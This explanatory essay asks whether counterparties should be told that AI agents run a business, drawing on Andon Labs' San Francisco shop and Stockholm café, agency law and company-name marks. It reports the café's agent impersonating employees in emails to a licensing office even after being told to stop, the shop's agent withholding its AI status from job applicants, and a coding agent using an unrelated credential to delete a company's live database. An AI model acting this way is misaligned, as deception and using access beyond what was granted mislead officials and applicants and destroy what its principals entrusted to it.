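# Should counterparties be told when a business is run by AI agents?

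## What it means for a business to be run by AI agents

A business is AI-run if AI agents make its day-to-day decisions, regardless of who owns it or does the physical work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as sending an email, reading the reply, placing an order and paying the bill. In 2026, AI agents ran a gift shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and a handful of small companies that an AI firm had bought. The agents set prices, chose suppliers and interviewed people for jobs. The shop and the café are experiments, and neither has made a profit.

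A counterparty is anyone a business transacts with, such as a customer, supplier, lender, landlord, job applicant or another AI agent. An agent, whether human or machine, acts for a principal, the person or organisation bound by the agreements it makes. When a bakery's buyer orders flour, the bakery is the principal and has to pay, even if the buyer is an AI agent. But the miller who receives the AI agent's order may not know that no person at the bakery chose the flour. A miller who knew might not care, or might ask for payment up front or a person's telephone number.

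Outsiders have never known much about who makes the decisions inside a firm, and they have mostly managed without knowing. Few shoppers ask whether a manager chose the price of milk or a spreadsheet calculated it. Until recently, though, outsiders could assume that a person at the firm had the authority to correct a mistake. A business run by AI agents may have no such person.

### Degrees of AI management

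A business's management status describes who makes its decisions, whether people, AI agents with human sign-off, or AI agents alone. These are three points on a range.

- People decide, and an AI answers customers. An airline's chatbot that recites refund rules written by managers belongs here.
- AI agents decide, and a person signs off. The agent drafts the order, the price list or the dismissal, and nothing happens until someone approves it.
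- AI agents decide, and people only own the business or do the physical work, such as unlocking the door and making the coffee.

Human sign-off is the hardest of these to assess, because it can mean an hour's review by someone with the figures in front of them or a click to approve the fortieth request of the day. A supplier cannot tell which from outside, and the owner may not know either unless someone records how often the human refuses.

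A business can also give AI agents more autonomy over some decisions than others. It may let an agent set prices alone but require a director to sign a lease. So we often can't say whether a business is AI-run without specifying which decisions we mean.

### Three facts that come apart

A counterparty might want to know whether it is talking to a machine, whether a machine makes the business's decisions, and which person or company is answerable if the deal goes wrong. People tend to treat these as one question. A bot disclosure, a statement that the speaker or writer in a conversation is a machine, covers only the first.

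A machine can speak for a person who makes the decisions. Recruiters told Semafor about job applicants who send an AI avatar, a digital double with their own face and voice, to a first-round interview. Lana Kersanava, a recruiter in Sydney, listened to one for about five minutes, then ended the call and disqualified the candidate. The voice was artificial, but a person had decided to apply, wanted the job and was answerable for the application.

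The reverse also occurs. At the Stockholm café, a customer can order from a human barista. If asked, the barista can truthfully deny being a machine, but the customer will learn nothing from that answer about the AI that hired the barista and bought the tomatoes. As for the third fact, a landlord or supplier can learn whom to sue from the company name on an invoice, but not who or what placed the order.

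### Andon Market, San Francisco

The two best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI agents behave when they run things in the real world. It had earlier worked with the AI developer Anthropic on an agent-run office vending shop. For its first high-street store, the company signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district. It then gave an agent, Luna, a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and instructed it to open a shop there and run it at a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the chief executive.

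The hiring bears most directly on what counterparties should know. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that Luna wrote a job listing, posted it on Indeed and other sites, and invited 20 candidates to a phone interview. The camera stayed off, according to Moneywise. Some applicants got an offer during the call. Lukas Petersson, who founded and runs Andon Labs with Axel Backlund, recalled that this took about three minutes. He also saw Luna reject people with strong computer science backgrounds, and Backlund recalled it objecting that a candidate had no retail experience. The two founders watched all this and did not step in.

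According to Andon's website, which Leib quotes, Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". Luna said, as The Next Web reports, that being AI-operated is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because the news would confuse candidates and probably put good ones off before they had looked at the job.

A language model generates an account of its own conduct when asked, so the account is weak evidence of why Luna behaved as it did. It may well be right about how applicants would react, though. If so, Luna withheld a fact that would have changed some people's decision to apply, which is roughly what lawyers mean by a material fact, and applicants would have wanted to know it for that reason.

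A candidate who asked and was truthfully told "yes, I am an AI" learned who was on the line, but not whether a person would review the decision or who would pay the wages. According to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), the company formally employs every worker in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though the company adds that this is the case "for now".

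In San Francisco, legal responsibility stayed with the humans at Andon Labs. The lab holds the lease and employs the staff, and Petersson has said that it would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. But an archived copy of Andon Market's website calls the shop "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and signs its motto "Luna, Owner". The website discloses the machine management very fully, yet it points a creditor towards an owner that has no assets and cannot appear in court.

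It is harder to establish what people approved at the shop, because the accounts conflict. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's site in Luna's name, replies to sceptics on the forum Hacker News. It describes dozens of decisions a day on vendors, pricing, orders, staff schedules and social media, most of them made without human input, and says Luna asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Moneywise reports that Andon staff approve significant purchases. A reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), concluded in September that Luna still needs human beings to "rubber stamp" whatever it decides. Felix Carson, the clerk on the shop floor, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described the AI as holding a checklist. He said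 that when Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from what each speaker counts as a decision. Ordering greeting cards is a decision, and so is ignoring an instruction to check the stockroom. The shop's management status is still open to argument, even though reporters have visited for months and its owners want the world to study it. If a rule made Andon Market declare its status in a single word, the word would differ depending on whether it was based on Luna's post, the SFGate reporter's account or Carson's.

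The shop's first dismissal shows how an AI and people can share a single decision. One worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy itself months before, then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. TIME's headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), attributes the dismissal to the AI alone. If the worker had wanted to contest the dismissal, it would have been useful to know who the employer was and that a person had reviewed the decision, and "an AI fired you" leaves out both facts.

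Customers at the shop generally know they are dealing with an AI, since they order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. Knowing this did not help John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess. According to The Next Web, they came to the shop in June for two mugs and found Luna offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or any other payment, because nobody had authorised it. The pair then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, dealing with broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived smashed. They needed a person with the power to sell them a mug. Reaching such a person is one form of recourse, which is what a wronged counterparty can do afterwards, including getting a refund, suing and collecting. Recourse starts with the name of the answerable company, but the name is of limited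 use to someone who needs an answer the same day.

### Andon Café, Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm's Vasastan neighbourhood and put a second agent, Mona, in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Fortune reports that Mona advertised for baristas, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without human help. Petersson describes the arrangement as having zero human "decision-makers".

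Here the company told customers plainly that an AI runs the café. The café greets those who notice the concept with "Welcome to Andon Cafe, the first cafe run by an AI", Business Today (2026) reports, and a telephone on the wall connects to Mona. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a large screen shows the takings and describes the café as an experiment by Andon Labs. Customers can still miss the disclosure. One visitor cited by Business Today found blue walls, quiet music and nothing in the room to suggest that the manager was a machine. Mona also works in cycles of about half an hour and is inactive between them, so the manager is almost certainly not active when a customer walks in.

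PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona, the AI running the café, impersonated two employees in emails to the city's alcohol licensing office during the café's first two weeks. Mona wrote under employees' names again after being told to stop.

The business was about as open with its customers as a business can be, but in the same weeks it deceived an official. Customers who came in encountered the greeting and the screen, while the licensing officer received an email signed with a person's name. The name was misleading on all three questions: it suggested that a human had written the email, that a person had decided to make the request, and that a particular employee stood behind it. Even an officer who had read about the AI café in the newspaper would have had good reason to think a member of staff had written this message. The two employees had an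 interest in this too, because someone whose name appears under a statement to a public authority may have to explain it, and they had written none of it.

The Stockholm café's legal position is ordinary. Andon Labs signed the lease. The café's website names the operating company as Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company, and lists an email address for Mona, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. A customer who had read "Andon Labs" on the screen might not connect the two names, but Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded Andon Labs in 2023 as Vectorview, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Fortune reports that the café also passed a Swedish labour inspection, so at least one authority found an employer to inspect.

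The published accounts of the café contain little about humans approving decisions beforehand and a good deal about humans correcting them afterward. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this story from Andon's own write-up and objects to the experiment on ethical grounds. The baristas put the surplus goods on a shelf, where they gave customers a better idea of how the café was managed than a notice could.

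Mona was still in charge in November. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded revenue. This hardly matters to a customer buying coffee. A supplier who gives the café thirty days to pay has more reason to care, but mainly about whether Vectorview AB is solvent, which the supplier would have to consider with any struggling café.

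### Businesses that change status and keep their name

Both Andon businesses were AI-run from the start and used this as a selling point. Skyfall AI instead planned to buy an existing small company and let AI run it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that by November 2026 Skyfall had bought three and was using a system called Steve-001 to run them. One had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it.

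Purchases of this kind are awkward for any disclosure scheme that relies on telling counterparties at the start of a relationship. A company keeps its registered name through a sale unless the new owner changes it. If the buyer takes over the shares, the company also keeps its contracts, debts and bank account. A supplier who agreed terms five years ago with a founder she knew may now be negotiating with software that uses the same letterhead and perhaps the same email address. The answerable company is the same and only its management status has changed, but she would not learn this from the share sale alone. The change can also quickly go the other way, when an owner switches the agent off after a bad month and puts a person back in charge.

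Such conversions may become more common. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, to anyone who wants to hand an organisation over to agents. The agents get email, a telephone, a browser and access to banking, according to Slashdot. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, so it may still host few businesses, but it changes who the agent acts for. At the shop and the café, the principal was a laboratory that was looking for its agents' failures and took on the lease and wages itself. On Pion the principal is whoever signs up. Those people will differ in how much money and patience they have, and they may not hang a screen on the wall.

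## The arguments for and against a duty to tell

On a platform such as Pion, whoever signs up chooses whether suppliers, staff and customers hear that agents run the business. A duty to tell would take that choice away. One case for such a duty rests on its consequences, and it has four premises:

1. Management status is material: a reasonable counterparty who knew it might refuse the deal or want different terms.
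2. The counterparty cannot learn it cheaply without help.
3. A counterparty who learns it can act on it and ends up better off.
4. The gain is larger than the cost of telling.

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, though it may fail only for some people. A miller who sells flour on thirty days' credit to a bakery where an AI agent does the buying could lose the price of the flour. A customer who pays for a loaf and eats it on the way home has almost nothing at stake, whoever set the price. So it makes more sense to test the premises on particular deals than on counterparties in general.

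People also argue for the duty on grounds of honesty and consent, and that argument can hold even if the information turns out to be useless to the counterparty.

### Does it matter who decides?

The answer depends partly on which legal test of materiality applies. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), by the UK's consumer law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority, says a business should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if the fact "might affect people's decisions". According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an omission as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Florida's rule for property sellers is narrower. Under *Johnson v. Davis* (1985), as summarised by the legal database Midpage, sellers must disclose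 facts they know to affect the property's value materially, if the buyer does not know them and cannot readily observe them.

Under a test based on decisions, AI management is almost automatically material, at least for now. Luna expected the news to put applicants off, and it was probably right. But this test also counts decisions based only on a dislike of machines. A test based on value is harder to meet, because someone has to show that AI management makes the flour bill less likely to be paid or the job worse.

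The main objection to the premise is the regulators' own position. The CMA tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm Cooley infers in *AI Agents and Consumer Law* that this responsibility falls on the business using the agent, not on the developer of the underlying model.

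The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, takes a similar line. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. No rule, statute or court ruling yet supports those remarks (Brinsa 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Still, if the bakery owes the money no matter who placed the order, the miller seems to have no more reason to ask about the agent than about which clerk was on duty.

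But liability only gives the miller a claim, which is worth what she can collect, less the cost and delay of collecting it. Suppose the bakery fails to pay for £2,000 of flour. If the company has £150 in the bank and rents its ovens, she may recover £150 at most, even if she wins in court. If the company is registered abroad, a lawyer may cost more than the debt. And if its only address is an inbox that an agent reads, she may spend weeks looking for someone who can settle the matter. This happened to the two customers who wanted mugs from Andon Market, although the lab behind the shop was in the same city.

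Human-run companies can be just as empty, remote and slow, so AI management is material on this ground only if it makes those conditions more common or more harmful. This is plausible, because one owner could use agents to run dozens of small companies with hardly any capital in each, and a company without staff has no person who might answer the phone. But AI-run businesses are too few and too new to have a record of unpaid debts, so this is still a conjecture.

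Some liability also depends on what a person intended, which is a problem when no person made the decision. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a US Senate hearing that hacking laws do not extend easily to agents. Zweifel-Keegan gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer.

Some losses are hard to put right with money. In April 2026 a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Brinsa, the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found another credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were lost too. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules but had also left it access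 to a credential that could delete everything. A rental firm choosing a software supplier would want to know about that credential and the missing confirmation step, but it would not have learned about either from the bare statement "we use AI agents".

Opponents of the duty can also point out that human-run firms need not reveal who makes their decisions. The miller has no right to learn whether the bakery's buyer is the founder, a trainee on her second day or a consultant in another country, though any of these could matter more than whether the buyer is a machine. The best answer is that the miller has met plenty of trainees and consultants and already allows for them, but she does not yet expect a business in which no person reads her emails. The CMA likewise advises openness about AI agents "especially if it might be a surprise". The case for a special duty will weaken if most bakeries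 come to buy flour through agents, because the miller will then assume she is dealing with one unless she hears otherwise.

A business's capital and track record may predict losses better than whether an AI agent runs it, and a lender would surely rather see three years of accounts than a statement of who makes the decisions. But a track record is evidence about the people who produced it. When an owner such as Skyfall buys a company and hands it to an agent, the company's credit file still shows five years of prompt payments, all made by a founder who has left. A supplier who relies on that file needs to know that the management has changed, though she would need to know this just as much if another person had replaced the founder.

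Knowing that AI agents run a business may also alert counterparties to a risk that no single firm's accounts would show. A miller who supplies twenty bakeries spreads her risk if a different person does the buying for each. If one AI model does the buying for all twenty, the same flaw could produce twenty bad orders in the same week.

### Asking, and waiting for honest firms to speak up

A counterparty who wants to know who runs a business can ask in one sentence. This only helps people who think to ask, who at present are those who have read about AI-run businesses. Asking works less well if the reply comes from the agent whose role is in doubt, or if there is nobody to ask, as when someone is deciding whether to answer a job advert.

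The law on human agents offers a precedent for putting the burden of disclosure on the agent's side. An agent who wants to avoid personal liability on a contract has to disclose the principal, and Williston notes in *The Law Of Contracts* that the other party has no duty to find out who the principal is. The agent is still liable even if the other party had the means of knowing.

Economists have a more ambitious argument that no duty is necessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) each argued in 1981 that sellers with something good to report will report it, and that buyers will then draw the right conclusion from everyone else's silence. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose, for example, that AI-run bakeries fall into five grades according to how closely a person supervises the buying agent, from grade 1, where nobody checks its orders, to grade 5, where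 a person reads every order. Each grade has the same number of bakeries, and millers offer better terms the higher they believe a bakery's grade to be.

- If every bakery keeps quiet, a miller can only assume the average, which is 3. Bakeries at grades 4 and 5 get worse terms than they would if she knew the truth, so they publish their grades.
- The silent bakeries are now those at 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The ones at grade 3 gain by publishing.
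- That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so those at grade 2 publish.
- Only grade 1 is still silent, and millers correctly conclude that a silent bakery has nobody watching.

The same reasoning applies to whether people or agents run a business. If millers prefer to deal with people, human-run bakeries will advertise that fact, and bakeries where a human signs off on decisions will then advertise that. Millers will infer that agents decide alone at any bakery that says nothing, so no law is needed to inform them.

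All of this assumes that a bakery cannot lie about its grade. Suppose instead that a bakery at grade 1 can write "a person reads every order" on its website, and the miller has no way to check. Writing the sentence is free, so bakeries at every grade do it. The miller therefore learns nothing from it and goes back to assuming a grade of 3. A bakery that really does pay someone to read the orders gets no better terms for saying so, which gives it a reason to stop and save the wages.

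A business's claim about how much its human managers oversee its AI agents is hard to verify. A restaurant can post the result of a hygiene inspection, but no inspector counts how often a manager rejects an agent's proposals. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised each task and what limits applied, because Ferguson puts so much weight on audit trails. An outside auditor could use these logs to check a claim of human review if the owner granted access.

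That suggests a milder policy than a duty to tell: punish false claims about who runs a business, create a way to check true ones, and let firms choose whether to disclose. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports experimental evidence against relying on this policy. The experiment was a game in which lying was impossible and disclosure was free. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could either report it truthfully or skip. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so a sender with a low number had an incentive to withhold it.

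In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should have reported it, and receivers should have guessed 1 whenever they saw a blank. In practice, senders reported less often, and most receivers consistently guessed too high when they saw a blank. Many guessed far above the average of the numbers that senders had withheld. Receivers kept making this mistake even though players took both roles and so knew from experience what a sender with a low number would want to do. Players did not learn the true number after each round, which is realistic for most purchases and for a miller who may never find out who had been ordering her flour.

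Jin and colleagues also tested ways to help receivers. Telling them the average of the numbers that senders had reported made no difference. Receivers did better when they learned what share of senders with each number had reported it, and senders then reported more often. The equivalent for AI-run businesses would be a published figure for how many do not disclose that AI agents run them, which would require identifying those businesses first.

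Jin and colleagues list older explanations for why unravelling fails, and two of them fit AI-run businesses well. First, sellers may avoid collecting information about their own quality so that nobody can demand it. An owner who never records how often the human reviewer refuses, for example, has no embarrassing figure to disclose. Second, sellers may hold back good news now because sharing it would make later silence harder to explain. A bakery that advertises its human buyer in March will find it harder to stay silent after switching to an AI agent in June.

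Counterparties disagree about whether being run by AI counts in a business's favor. Some customers visited Andon Market because an AI runs it. A business in that position will advertise its AI manager to tourists but leave it out of a credit application.

### Acting on the answer, and what telling costs

A miller who learns that an agent buys a bakery's flour can ask for payment on delivery, limit the bakery's credit, or require the phone number of a person who can bind the company. A job applicant can only walk away or ask for a person to review a rejection, and if she needs the wages, she will probably take the interview anyway. A supplier halfway through a fixed contract when an agent takes over may not be able to do anything until the contract comes up for renewal.

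Even the miller gains only if the information improves what she does. If she already insists on payment on delivery, a sensible precaution with any unfamiliar bakery, learning whether an AI runs the bakery adds nothing. The information helps only if she can use it to identify customers who need more care than she now takes. It could also mislead her. She might impose harsh terms on a well-run bakery because a machine does the buying, and lose its business to a less suspicious mill. This is a machine penalty, which means worse treatment for a party that others believe to be an AI, when its conduct is the same.

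Printing a disclosure on an invoice is cheap, but a duty to tell has larger drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what the disclosure should say and keep it up to date, which is hard when reporters, staff and the owner cannot agree on who runs a single gift shop. Well-run businesses suffer the machine penalty along with bad ones. Part of the miller's gain is also the bakery's loss. If she stops giving thirty days' credit and asks for payment on delivery, the bakery has to find the cash a month sooner, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The net benefit has to come from preventing bad orders and ending disputes sooner.

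Making the owner pay for the agent's mistakes might protect the miller better than a duty to tell. The economist Rasmusen (2004) observes that the damage from an agent's mistake has to fall on the principal, the agent or the third party, and that it matters how the law allocates it. An AI agent has no money, so the loss must fall on the owner or the miller. The owner can read the agent's logs, lower its spending limit or switch it off, and the miller can do none of this. It is therefore probably more efficient to make the owner pay, and to require insurance or a deposit to ensure the money is available. Such a rule would cover the miller whether or not she knew about the agent. A duty to tell is most useful where there is no insurance or deposit, and for harms that money cannot repair, such as a deleted database or a month spent waiting for a reply.

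### Honesty and consent

Suppose the bakery's agent signs its emails "Anna, Purchasing", though there is no Anna. The bakery always pays the miller on time, so she loses nothing. Many people would still say that the bakery wronged her, because it got her agreement by giving her a false belief. On this view it does not matter whether she could have used the truth to get better terms, so the argument does not depend on the premise that counterparties would end up better off.

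How far it reaches depends on what the bakery did. Signing as Anna is a lie, as was Mona's use of its baristas' names. "Our team reviews every order" is a half-truth if the team approves forty orders with one click, because the words are defensible but the miller is left believing something false. An agent that orders flour and signs with only the bakery's name is silent about whether a person is involved. Few people would defend the lie or the half-truth, and the CMA warns businesses that their agents can mislead customers by what they leave out as well as by what they say. Silence is disputed, because it deceives the miller only if she reasonably assumes that a person is involved and the bakery has reason to know that she does.

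A duty to answer truthfully is also much lighter than a duty to volunteer the information. By Andon's account, Luna met the first duty but not always the second. A duty to answer requires nothing of a business until somebody asks, and asking is good evidence that the fact matters to that person. Regulators do not have to decide in advance which counterparties need to know. But the duty protects only people who are already suspicious, because someone who has never imagined that software could run a bakery will not ask whether it does.

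The programmer Simon Willison objected to the Stockholm café because AI managers waste the time of people who "have not opted into the experiment", which he describes as stealing. Mona, the café's AI manager, applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. Mona also sent suppliers several emails at a time headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its mistaken orders.

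His complaint is a good argument for consent, but it only partly supports a duty to tell. A supplier who learns that an AI runs the café and keeps selling to it has more or less accepted the arrangement. But a police officer who receives a permit application cannot decline to process it, and would have to correct the same sketch even if told that an AI drew it. Willison asks instead that operators keep a human in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people. That would help public officials, and anyone else who has to respond, more than a notice would.

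His objection also relies partly on the word "experiment". Andon Labs set up the café to see how an agent would fail, and people generally expect researchers to ask before involving others in a study. An owner who uses an agent only to sell coffee is not studying anyone. Suppliers often put up with disorganised human customers without having consented to it, so the complaint against such an owner has to rest on deception or on the amount of time wasted.

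### What agency law lets a party keep quiet

Courts have long dealt with a related kind of nondisclosure. An undisclosed principal does business through an agent while the other party believes the agent is acting for herself. The other party can end up in a contract with someone they have never heard of, which most areas of contract law don't allow. Dempster (2022) explains in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine* that the hidden principal can enforce the contract, and that the other party, on discovering the principal, can sue either the principal or the agent, but not both. Judges and scholars regularly call the rule an anomaly.

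One justification is that people in business mostly do not mind who they are dealing with. Dempster quotes the English judge Lord Justice Diplock, who held in 1968 that in an ordinary commercial contract an agent may assume that the other side is willing to deal with whoever the agent represents (the principal). The agent may not assume this if the other side has shown that it is unwilling, or if the circumstances should have made that clear. So a party who cares who the principal is generally has to say so.

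In the leading American case, *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co* (Cardozo, 1914), a paving company suspected that a competitor would refuse to quote it a price for asphalt blocks, so it had a man named Booth order them in his own name. The blocks were unfit for sale, and the company sued. The competitor replied that it would never have sold to the company had it known who was buying. Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected this defence. The seller had meant to contract with Booth and had done so. Booth had said nothing about his principal, and nobody had asked him. The contract stood even though the buyer had privately believed that its name would spoil the deal.

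Cardozo wrote, however, that the contract may become voidable if an agent is asked and falsely denies that the principal has an interest in the deal. The deceived party could then choose to cancel the contract or keep it. He put this cautiously because Booth had told no such lie, and he left open whether such a lie would always be material enough to undo a contract that both sides had already carried out.

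These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, agency is a relationship between one person and another, and Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, notes that a computer program cannot legally be an agent. The hidden fact also differs, because Booth concealed who was buying, while an AI-run bakery usually gives its company name and conceals only who or what chose the flour. If the law lets a buyer keep quiet about its identity, opponents of a duty to tell can fairly ask why the bakery should have to volunteer a lesser fact.

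One reply is that Booth was personally liable to the asphalt seller on the contract, and Cardozo stressed that the seller had the benefit of Booth's character and substance, whereas an AI agent has no assets and cannot be sued. But a miller who knowingly sells to a bakery company through its human buyer cannot normally sue the buyer either, so the reply is strong only where a business presents the AI itself as the party to the deal, as Andon Market did when its website named Luna as owner. English courts have sometimes stopped a hidden principal from enforcing a written contract that described the agent as "owner" or "proprietor", according to Dempster. By analogy, a company that let its AI agent sign as owner might have trouble enforcing the contract.

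The American Law Institute also sets out a rule that would help the miller. An undisclosed principal cannot get out of a deal by citing private instructions that gave the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, a bakery could not cancel a large flour order by showing that its prompt told the agent to spend no more than £500.

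For now, a miller who cares who does the bakery's buying does best to ask in writing, before the first delivery, whether a person approves its orders and who that person is. The bakery then knows that the answer matters to her. A refusal to answer is informative, and a false answer may give her a way out of the contract that silence would not have.

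## A mark in the company's name

A mark in a bakery's registered name could show a miller that AI agents run the business. Such a mark would be an entity-name flag, a word or abbreviation that the law requires in a company's registered name to show what kind of company it is, such as "Ltd" in Britain or "GmbH" in Germany. The registrar refuses to register the company without it. The company must then use its full name on contracts and invoices, so people see the mark even if they never look the company up. Readers are supposed to know what the mark means and adjust, perhaps by asking for payment on delivery.

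Governments have managed the clerical part of this for about 170 years. It is much less clear how often readers adjust.

### "Limited"

Before 1855, setting up a company with limited liability in England required the approval of Parliament or the Crown (Chaplin, 2016, *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England*). Shareholders in such a company can lose what they put in, but creditors cannot pursue them for the company's unpaid debts. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 opened this arrangement to companies generally. The danger was that suppliers would go on giving credit as if the owners were still personally liable for the firm's debts.

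The peer who moved the bill in the House of Lords relied on the name to prevent this. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that a company could already limit its liability by agreeing a special term with each person it dealt with, as insurers did, but that this was impractical for a firm with a great many small transactions. The bill instead required companies to paint "limited liability" conspicuously on their premises and print it at the head of their bills and papers. Everyone who dealt with them would then have "full knowledge of the condition and circumstances of the Company", and he thought a creditor would have no right to complain.

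Parliament replaced the Act within a year but kept the mark. Section 30 of the *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*, in the Irish Statute Book, required a limited company to display its name outside every office in easily legible letters, engrave it on its seal, and include it in advertisements, cheques, invoices and receipts. A company that failed to put up its name faced a fine of up to £5, and up to £5 more for each day the name stayed off. The mark also needs protection from companies with no right to it. In Britain today an unlimited company cannot put "limited" in its name, as the law firm Burness Paull explains in *What's in a name*.

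Members of Parliament disagreed about whether people would distrust the word "limited", overlook it or find it reassuring. Hansard's *Limited Liability Bill* records the Commons debate of July 1855, in which W. Brown, who did business with France and the United States, said that limited liability had always injured a firm's credit with him. Another opponent, Strutt, feared that anyone who expected limited traders to find no credit was "over-estimating the prudence of the country". Robert Lowe, who introduced the 1856 bill, thought the word might reassure people. Hansard reports him saying that a limited company had "something like prudence and caution" on the face of it, because its shareholders had declined to risk everything they owned.

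Owners were slow to adopt limited liability. Lowe told the Commons in February 1856 that 142 companies had applied under the first Act and eight had obtained limited liability. Chaplin cites a historian's calculation that limited corporations still made up only 10% of "important" English firms in 1885. This slow start is poor evidence that creditors were paying attention to the word. Owners may have feared that it would make credit harder to get, but Lowe blamed a commercial crisis for the early figures, and historians have found little enthusiasm among businessmen for limited liability itself.

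The courts assumed that creditors knew they were dealing with a limited company, or at least that they should have known. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, turned his business into a limited company in 1892 and held all but six of its 20,007 shares. He took part of the price as debentures, which are loans secured on the company's assets and repaid before its debts to ordinary suppliers. When the company failed, the suppliers got nothing, and the lower courts ordered Salomon to make good £7,733. The House of Lords reversed this in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1896). Lord Herschell reasoned that the creditors had notice that the company was limited and could have learned from the register who held the shares. Lord Watson accepted a lower judge's remark that creditors never think of examining the register of debentures, but he thought a creditor who did not take the trouble "must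 bear the consequences of his own negligence".

The judges treated the word "Limited" as notice without needing to know whether any leather merchant had thought about it. In 1925 a New Zealand newspaper, preserved in the archive Papers Past, wrote that the word stands out "like an electric sign" as a warning to creditors that they can look only to the company for payment. The word may well have been that visible, but creditors could still have ignored it.

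In a more recent example, entrepreneurs in Germany have been able to choose between two very similar kinds of limited company since 2008. A GmbH needs at least €25,000 of capital, while a UG can start with €1. German company law (GmbHG, *§ 5a Entrepreneurial company*) requires a UG to carry "UG (haftungsbeschränkt)" in its name. According to a research summary published by LSE, this lets outside investors easily tell the two apart. The law firm von Engelhardt warns founders who depend on a standing credit line for deliveries that a UG will probably not get one.

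If the warning is accurate, the suffix affects German suppliers as a flag is meant to. But the warning is one firm's advice to potential clients, not a count of refusals. A supplier might also refuse credit because the company has very little money, which she could discover without the suffix. Besides requiring the suffix, German law protects suppliers by making a UG put a quarter of its annual profit, after deducting earlier losses, into a reserve.

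"Limited" and "UG" have two advantages that a mark for AI management would lack. First, they describe facts that depend on registration, so a company cannot acquire limited liability by quietly changing how it works. Second, each tells a creditor something definite. A miller who sees "Limited" knows that she cannot collect from the shareholders, and can ask one of them for a personal guarantee. If she saw "AI" at the end of a bakery's name, she would not know whether to worry about the size of the orders, the payment of the bill or the chance of reaching a person.

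### "DAO"

The closest existing thing to a mark for machine management comes from Wyoming's rules for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is a group whose members pool money and vote through programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. These programs, called smart contracts, carry out the group's rules automatically, for instance by releasing a payment once a vote passes. In the United States a DAO is usually a general partnership by default, so its members face unlimited personal liability, as the law firm Kramer Levin explains in *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO*. In July 2021 Wyoming began letting DAOs register as a type of limited liability company (LLC).

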